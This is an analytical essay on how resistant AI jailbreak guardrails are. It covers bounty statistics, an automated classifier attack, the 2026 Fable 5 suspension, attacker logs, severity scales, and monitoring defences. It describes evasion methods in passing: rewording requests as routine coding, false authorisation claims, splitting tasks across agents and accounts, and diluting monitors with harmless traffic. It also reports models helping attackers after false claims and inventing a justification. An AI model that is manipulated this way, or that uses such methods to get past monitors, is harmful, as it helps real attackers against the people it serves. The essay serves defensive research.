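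The final system has the lowest measured rate, but the two-stage system without a probe has the lowest upper bound, because red teamers tested it almost three times as much. The evidence that the final system is better than the oldest one is weaker than the nearly fourfold difference in rates suggests. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

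The contests also changed between systems. Anthropic had offered up to $25,000 in an earlier bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the oldest system in the table. Before testing the two-stage system, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading lists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, but the researchers also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Participants may therefore have reported fewer of these attacks, even though one that answers six or seven questions still counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

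The time per finding doesn't settle the comparison either. The researchers note that the one vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest finding in any other system. But 30 hours is also the final system's average, since it had only one finding, and the two-stage system averaged 33 hours.

### Attempts that are not independent

The upper bounds assume that the attempts were independent, but they were not. Red teamers made about 114 attempts per hour on the final system, so many must have been small variations on earlier ones or the work of scripts. If each distinct idea took 100 attempts to try out, the 198,000 attempts would represent about 2,000 ideas, and the upper bound would be one success in about 420 ideas. An operator who expects thousands of inventive attackers would find that much less reassuring than one success in 42,000 attempts.

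Attackers also learn from failure, as the end of the public demonstration suggests, so their later attempts may succeed more often. And the bounds apply only to people like those who took part. For example, the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in its abstract that red teamers found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts against the two-stage system. By the Poisson calculation, the rate should be below one in 190,000. Yet the longer version of the paper adds in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

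### An automated attack on two companies' classifiers

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that an automated attack beat two deployed classifiers while receiving only "blocked" or "allowed" as feedback. Beating Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330, while beating OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

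The 660,000 queries are more than three times the number red teamers made against the final system in the table, so a human contest of that size can't represent an attacker whose program learns from every response.

The low prices exclude most of the work the attack required. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people with smaller query budgets. The institute withheld its code and some details to keep the attack from spreading.

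The accounts it used were also exempt from closure. So many flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned, which would make the attack much more expensive under the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and each flag cost the attacker $5, as in the earlier example, the attack on Anthropic's system would cost about $1.65 million. The experiment therefore measured how well the classifiers resist attack when nobody acts on the flags. Both companies have since added specific protections against the attack, and the institute recommends batch-level monitoring.

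### How long experts need

UK AISI's own red team has also timed its attacks. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. This matches a separate statement by the institute that two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort required. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

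Jailbreaking took 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so the time for biological misuse is a poor guide to the strength of a model's other safeguards. Differences in models' capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the gains in resistance to work on safeguards.

These times are much shorter than the 27 hours red teamers needed on average for a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's older design. The difference doesn't necessarily mean the models Davies described were weaker, because the institute's testers have years of practice against many companies' systems and the bounty required detailed answers to eight questions.

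### Testing in 2026

Developers now automate much of the search themselves. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and it continues the search while the model is in use. At the rental price of $1 per GPU hour assumed earlier, that would cost more than $700,000, about 2,000 times the cost of running the institute's attack on Anthropic.

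OpenAI also added classifiers that read GPT-5.6's activations for signs of cybersecurity misuse. OpenAI worked further on refusal training for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the model's own refusals and don't show how many attempts an adaptive attacker would need to get past the whole system.

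*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the study by Timm and colleagues, estimates that a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,000. That is far more than the institute's $330, but the study left out adaptive attacks like the institute's, and the $330 excludes months of development. An attacker might spend much more than $14,000 developing a new adaptive method, then much less than that on each jailbreak.

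Bounties are also starting to rate the severity of jailbreaks as well as count them. For a HackerOne programme on cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic has drafted a scale for scoring how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. A confidential technique that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability until it becomes public, when it gets the maximum score.

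## Evidence from deployed systems and real attackers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and suspended it three days later, after US officials learned of a way past its guardrails. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic and the government agreed that researchers had got the model to do something it was supposed to refuse, but disagreed about how serious that was.

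### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. It released Fable 5 to the public with guardrails meant to block the most dangerous of those abilities. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations attacked the guardrails for thousands of hours in total.

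Researchers at Amazon then found that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but did much of the same work when they reworded the request as an ordinary programming task. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials on June 11.

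On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments from Anthropic. The company's own list of commitments includes giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and promptly reporting significant jailbreaks to it.

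### How serious was the bypass?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the bypass as a potential narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later ran the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic asked to write the exploit succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

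The comparison shows that Amazon's results gave an attacker little that was new. Because the test used simple, known flaws, it doesn't show whether the same wording would also get the model to look for difficult flaws in harder code.

Government officials described a more serious problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Fortune. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused a fix, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take the model down within 90 minutes.

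Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the updated safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the claim that six companies had unlocked the model's full abilities within days.

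Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. The company asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the model had done what defenders need, which is to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar case and asking the government to lift the controls. Unlike most commentators, Moussouris had read the report, but she reviewed it at Anthropic's request, and her review doesn't establish what the other five companies found.

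Other tests suggest that the guardrails were strong but that experts could still break them. CNAS notes that Anthropic, in its documentation for Fable 5, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic also says that no tester found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if UK AISI's technique worked on only some kinds of request. Two months earlier, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

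### The fix and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the few cases the classifier misses, the model's answer may be too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and a different one could get through much more often. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can grow large over many distinct rewordings, as the earlier calculations showed.

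Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block it with a new classifier, but she was right that defenders would be worse off. The company acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Those extra false positives enlarged the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Anthropic had already made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

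| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
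| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some false positives |

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers' technique unlocked nothing beyond routine defensive work, which the classifiers had blocked only as a precaution.

Any classifier would have difficulty separating the second category from the third. Whether a flaw is hard to find depends on the code and on what other models can do at the time, and requests in the two categories may read the same, so even perfect interpretation of the wording wouldn't be enough to distinguish them. Anthropic therefore has to choose between blocking a lot of ordinary security work and letting some high-risk searches through.

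Security workers noticed the choice at once. The open letter describes the protections as so aggressive that they became a source of humour on launch day, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports complaints that the model wouldn't perform basic defensive tasks. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users get an answer from a weaker model instead of none. Anthropic's two posts on the safeguards give no false positive rate, so it is hard to judge how much the safeguards hinder legitimate work.

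False positives can obstruct legitimate work in an emergency. Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, calls this the "safety penalty". In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its systems when its main cloud-based language model refused to analyse the forensic data. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The same article describes Cisco researchers getting information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. A guardrail can thus block legitimate experts and still let a patient attacker through.

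### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic responded with the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale mentioned earlier, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

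| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public or very easy to find |

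If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends there with a rating of CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

By the same rule, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, and would rate far higher if the officials who spoke of full Mythos abilities are right. With a shared scale, the two sides would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, but not who was correct.

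Because the scale measures severity against other tools, jailbreaks of Fable 5 get a lower severity rating when a rival releases a more capable model with weak guardrails, even though Fable 5 is no safer than before. This makes sense for deciding which reported jailbreaks to fix first, since an attacker who can use the rival model gains little from the jailbreak, but it is less suitable for measuring how well a guardrail resists attack.

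The third axis, ease of weaponisation, bears most directly on repeated attempts, since a jailbreak that needs many retries gets a lower score. The draft scores this axis from the point where the attacker already has the technique, so retries needed to use a jailbreak lower the score, but queries spent finding it do not. An automated search might need hundreds of thousands of queries, as UK AISI's did, and still produce a jailbreak that works on nearly every later request. That jailbreak would score high for ease and, until someone published it, low for discoverability. A technique that fails on four out of five uses would lose points for ease.

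The axis also includes human effort, but a program can retry with no human effort. So whether many retries should lower a severity score depends on how the operator responds to flagged queries.

Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if several open jailbreaks were more dangerous together. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

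CNAS proposes different axes for the government's own use: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and universality roughly match Anthropic's first two axes, and diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no direct counterpart on Anthropic's scale, separates jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that last through a whole conversation or a long task with tools. The distinction is useful because an attacker who wants to carry out a whole operation needs the jailbreak to keep working. CNAS would also have government bodies reproduce each attack and test it on other companies' models, so the rating wouldn't depend on the developer.

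In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed with its own proposed system for rating jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are similar to the first three axes in Anthropic's draft. Like that draft, it borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

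A CVSS score describes a flaw in a particular piece of code, and that flaw normally stays the same until someone patches it. A jailbreak may stop working from one day to the next because the operator has retrained a classifier, and it may work only for some requests or only on some tries. Two assessors could therefore give the same jailbreak different scores unless they agree on the test requests, the number of attempts and the date.

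### Newer models since the redeployment

FAR.AI's tests in July, which covered only combinations of known techniques, found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Governments have also begun to limit who can use new models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can attack a guardrail, which may matter more than modestly improving the guardrail.

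Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests the models released in November 2026 with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and reports the chance that their safeguards fail within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every request were equally hard and every attempt independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. These estimates suggest that a fourfold reduction in an already low failure rate is useful, but that neither rate would stop someone who can keep trying.

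### What real attackers do

The attackers whose records have come to light mostly used simpler methods than the automated searches that testers spend months on. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of hackers' prompt logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which store a user's instructions on the user's own machine. *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) explains that the hackers had accidentally exposed these files online.

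Talos found that most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no elaborate encoding or sophisticated tricks. Some attackers said they owned the equipment they were attacking, while others described the work as a hacking competition or part of a bug bounty. A few stored such claims in files or memories that the model read at the start of each session, so they didn't have to repeat them.

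Talos uses "guardrails" for both the main model's refusals and blocks by an outside classifier, without distinguishing them. In the cases it describes, the model itself usually objected or gave in during the conversation. The logs are therefore stronger evidence about refusal training than about outside classifiers, and they don't show whether the classifiers on Fable 5 would block the same requests.

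One attacker with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model had already delivered the basic tool when it began to object, after it became clear that the attacker was using a large number of other people's devices. By then the attacker appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The later refusal left the attacker with a copy of the tool but made every repair to it difficult.

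In another case, the model correctly identified a bulk email campaign as close to phishing. The operator then falsely claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. The model reversed its judgement without evidence and even invented an explanation for file names that contradicted the claim. The operator had to add only this one false statement, and because he hadn't disguised the task, the answer lost none of its usefulness.

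Paraphrase training wouldn't help much with such requests. The classifiers in the theoretical sections fail because an attacker makes harmful text look harmless. Here the text is often accurate about what the attacker wants done and false only about who has authorised it. A professional tester with a contract might send the same words, so even a better classifier couldn't distinguish the two from the query alone. The operator would have to check the user's identity or authorisation some other way.

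Some models did require that kind of proof. When one user wanted to probe a company's systems, the model required a link to a bug bounty or a written agreement, but at other times the same user only had to repeat the words "bug bounty". Talos found similar inconsistency in 64 sessions from a Brazilian operator. The model refused to run a dangerous exploit against a live website, but in other sessions it helped with password attacks after the operator claimed to own the site. In one of these attacks it tried about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked. Inconsistent refusals give attackers a reason to keep trying, even if they have no plan for what to change.

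The most capable group that Talos describes, which used a toolkit called Hephaestus, divided its campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents. Each agent received a small task in neutral language, and none received the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that any model objected, and the group breached several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. A guardrail that checks each query separately may classify them all correctly and still miss the attack.

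When a model refused, the attacker could switch to another. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade one model to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model that complied immediately. With its help, the attacker copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The first model's refusals delayed the attacker and perhaps lowered the quality of the attack. A guardrail on the most capable model mainly prevents harm that attackers couldn't do with an unguarded model, which is the reasoning behind the first axis of Anthropic's scale.

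Attackers elsewhere also rely on old prompts. The security company Bitsight found jailbreak prompts from as early as 2023 still circulating on criminal forums. That doesn't prove the prompts still work, since sellers and beginners have little reason to test them on current models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a more worrying report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack planning.

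These cases suggest that the simplest protections deserve more attention than they get in research on adaptive attacks. An attacker who gives up after one refusal, or relies on a single false claim, is much weaker than the automated attacks in the previous section. But the attackers in Talos's logs had no need to try harder, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how they would respond to a stronger guardrail. If operators start to verify claims of permission, some of these attackers will stop and others will learn better methods.

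### Attacks that nobody reports

Talos could study only attackers who left their logs exposed. Careful attackers are less likely to make that mistake, and people who use a chatbot in a browser may leave no such logs. The sample may also miss attackers whose requests a model refused immediately, because a short failed conversation leaves little to find. Talos doesn't report how many harmful requests the logs contain or what share succeeded, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate. It also acknowledges that it couldn't always tell criminals from legitimate testers.

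Operators have far more data, but they too see only what they detect. Suppose a company confirms 20 jailbreaks in a month. There were about 25 in total if its monitoring detects 80% of successful attacks, or about 200 if it detects 10%, and the company can't tell which from the count alone. It could estimate the detection rate by having red teamers send known jailbreaks through the live system and checking how many are detected, but it would still learn little about techniques the red teamers don't know.

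Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. This helps with attacks discovered within that time. If an attacker waits months to use an answer, the first visible sign of the jailbreak may appear after the conversation has been deleted.

Many known jailbreaks also never become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report one, and that their bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbid participants to disclose findings without consent, even after a fix. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a finding without signing a confidentiality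 agreement and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but it pays nothing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because a successful jailbreak damages their reputation and a written record of it could help someone sue them. They want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and publish totals. Their organisations research AI safety, and FAR.AI tests models for developers, so they also have a professional interest in the subject. The same caution applies to Talos and Bitsight, whose parent businesses sell security products, and to officials defending an unusual order.

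In the Fable 5 case, nearly every public claim about the bypass came from someone with a stake in the outcome. The most useful evidence was evidence that others could repeat, such as Anthropic's finding that eight named models could write the same exploit. A clearing house would provide more such evidence if it reproduced each jailbreak and published the number of attempts, the models tested and the results.

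## Defences that track attackers across queries

If a guardrail judges each query alone, an attacker can keep rewording a blocked request, and the earlier failures don't make the next attempt any harder. If the operator keeps a record of blocked queries, each failure adds to the evidence against the sender, and the operator can rate-limit the account, close it or review its other queries. UK AISI ran its automated attack on accounts that were exempt from closure. It recommends batch-level monitoring, and mentions banning accounts after repeated flags as one example.

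### What a flag costs the attacker

Debenedetti and colleagues measure an attack's efficiency with a formula that adds an extra penalty for each flagged query, so an attack that makes few queries in total may still be inefficient if many of them are flagged. When they ran existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged, depending on the attack. They then built versions that make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones.

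On a commercial filter for indecent images, the original version of one attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The stealthier version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. Under a similar rule, the original attack would need 25 accounts and the stealthier one 12. The stealthier version is cheaper even if the penalty for a flag is only equal to the price of one query.

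Avoiding flags can also take too many queries. The stealthy version of another attack saved about 340 flags but added more than a million unflagged queries, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding one flag is worth at least 3,300 ordinary queries. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues guess that a flag is between 1,000 and 10,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query, so it is unclear whether the stealthy version is worthwhile. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that they overlooked the burden of unflagged queries. Their formula does include it, but they often set it to zero when comparing attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that testers report total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

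### Rate limits and account closure

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. Twitter, for example, limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day. At that rate, one account would need 275 days to send the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers, but 660 accounts could send them in about ten hours. Operators can't set the limit very low, because some businesses send thousands of harmless queries an hour.

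Closing accounts after a set number of flags is more selective. Suppose the operator closes an account at its tenth flag and each replacement costs the attacker $50, or $5 per flag, as assumed earlier. The table shows what an attack of 660,000 queries would need.

| Share of queries flagged | Flags | Accounts | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330,000 | 33,000 | $1,650,000 |
| 10% | 66,000 | 6,600 | $330,000 |
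| 1% | 6,600 | 660 | $33,000 |

The last row is probably too favourable to the attacker, who learns most from a query when they can't predict the verdict. If the guardrail flags half of the queries, each verdict can carry one bit of information. If it flags 1%, a verdict carries at most about 0.08 bits on average. An attacker who needed all the information from the original verdicts would need about 12 times as many queries, and would use up some 8,200 accounts instead of 660. The increase could be smaller if their search had wasted most of that information.

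Some attackers can obtain accounts in these numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. The companies were collecting answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. They had less reason than someone searching for a jailbreak to send queries that a guardrail for dangerous topics would flag, so their accounts could last longer. A lone attacker would have much more trouble getting 33,000 accounts.

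Closing accounts after three flags instead of ten would raise the number of accounts the attacker needs from 33,000 to 110,000, but it would also close the accounts of more harmless users. The next table shows this risk for harmless users who each send 1,000 queries, assuming that flags occur independently.

| User's flag rate | Expected flags | Chance of closure at three flags | Chance of closure at ten flags |
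|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.4% | less than one in a billion |
| 0.5% | 5 | 88% | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | over 99% | 54% |

Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. That is an average over all users, and flags are concentrated among people such as biologists and security engineers, whose ordinary work resembles what the guardrail is meant to catch. Flags also cluster in time, because someone whose legitimate request is refused will often reword it and try again, just as an attacker would. Flags have to expire even for an average user, who would get about ten of them over 20,000 queries.

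Penalties can also rise in steps. Under the policy that Debenedetti and colleagues describe, Meta restricts an account for 30 days after ten violations and can close it after further ones. A short restriction harms a wrongly flagged user less than closing the account would, and it still slows an attacker who needs thousands of attempts.

### Remembering what one user has asked

Counting a user's flagged queries doesn't help when the guardrail flags none of them. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions and combines the answers elsewhere. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), using 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. The best conventional jailbreak raised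 this to 18.7%, and a decomposition attack directed by a weak model raised it to 50.6%.

Llama Guard 3 detected jailbreak prompts with an AUC of 0.71, but reached only 0.60 on the pieces of decomposed questions. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Training Llama Guard 3 on examples of the same attacks raised its AUC to 0.89 on jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on the pieces.

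A defence can judge a window of a user's recent queries together. This worked when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones, which pushed the harmful queries out of the window. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a defence for traffic without user identities, found that a simple window monitor had a false positive rate above 10%.

Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them as a group. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard, so the benefit depends on a model that can work out what the prompts have in common. Attackers could still raise the false positive rate considerably by adding enough harmless queries. The test also assumed that the operator could trace all of a person's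 queries to that person.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

An attacker can keep each account's history short by spreading queries across many accounts. Batch-level monitoring can compare queries from different accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a system that makes these comparisons while users wait for their answers.

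The system first gives each request a suspicion score, as an ordinary monitor would. It then uses the request's embedding to assign it to a cluster of similar requests from any account. When one request scores high enough, or a cluster contains several moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to block the new request. About 99% of requests skip this last step and have almost no added delay.

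The test attack used a coordinating model that divided hacking exercises among separate accounts, so that each account received only a small, ordinary-looking engineering task. The researchers hid the resulting conversations in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it. With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, while an ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.5%.

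The improvement is modest, and the false positive rates are too high for automatic closure. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.5% would block about 400 harmless conversations. On a public service, probably far less than 1% of conversations are harmful, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

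The researchers' most useful result on repeated jailbreak attempts came from two months of red teaming, in which six people who could see the monitor's scores and clusters made more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user IDs. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as distributed attacks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt after switching accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, so an attacker who tries thousands of similar wordings leaves evidence that a new account doesn't erase. Red teamers delayed the review by spreading related requests over several clusters, and the researchers then changed the system to search more than one cluster.

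Groups of honest users also behave alike, which limits how sensitive any such monitor can be. Students ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. Using real chatbot traffic and simulated distillation campaigns, Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that a monitor can spot a campaign only when no group of honest users looks more unusual that week.

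If a harmless group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a fraction π of weeks, and a monitor raises false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, the monitor can detect the attack with probability at most α/π. For example, if such a group appears in one week out of ten and the false alarm rate is 1%, the monitor can detect the attack at most 10% of the time.

In Khilar's final test, monitors that compared accounts caught 86% to 100% of simple distillation campaigns in a given week, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that checked each account separately caught almost no campaigns. The best method caught 50% to 96% of campaigns that mixed in ordinary prompts. But harmless groups running a standard mathematics test from several accounts set off one monitor about 80% of the time, as often as real distillation did.

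The attackers also made up at least 14% of the accounts in the main tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, no monitor both kept false alarms low and caught many campaigns. Fifty attackers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. Khilar didn't test jailbreak searches, which may be easier to find than distillation because many of their queries already stand out from ordinary traffic by triggering flags.

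Other evidence can partly make up for this weakness. When Khilar's monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts known, it found 96% to 100% of the total, although this test used ideal thresholds and assumed the campaign's size was known. An operator who links a few accounts through payment details or network addresses could then use the content of their queries to find the rest.

### When the operator cannot link accounts

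*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what is possible when the operator can't link an attacker's accounts. The attacker splits a harmful programming task into pieces that honest users also request, and sends each piece from a separate account.

Suppose ten honest users ask for the same piece of code as the attacker, and nothing distinguishes the eleven requests. To be sure of stopping the attack, the operator must block all eleven. Blocking them all half of the time would halve the attacker's chance of success but turn away five honest users on average. For an attacker who gets one try at each piece, the lowest success rate that an ideal defender can guarantee across all tasks is

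max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the expected number of honest requests blocked and D is the number the defender would have to block to stop every task. In a collection of 91 tasks with 11,393 matching honest requests, D was 1,998, or 17.5% of those requests. A defender who may block only 1% of them can't guarantee a success rate below about 94%.

Retries make the problem worse. Suppose a task has several pieces, each attempt at a piece passes with probability r, and the attacker can make R independent attempts at each piece. The chance of getting every piece is then the product of 1 − (1 − r)^R over the pieces. With four pieces and r at 50%, the attacker succeeds 6% of the time with one attempt per piece, 77% with four and 98% with eight.

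Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences, including versions of TwinGate and of the clustering monitor described above. They allowed each to block at most 1% of the matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On new kinds of task, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second. A hypothetical defender who knew which accounts shared their answers stopped every attack without blocking any honest request, so the defences failed because they lacked that information.

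This result is less discouraging for jailbreaks than for decomposition, because the researchers kept only tasks whose pieces are all acceptable in isolation. Someone attempting a jailbreak keeps rewording a request that is harmful in itself, and any versions the guardrail flags provide evidence of an attack, which decomposition never produces.

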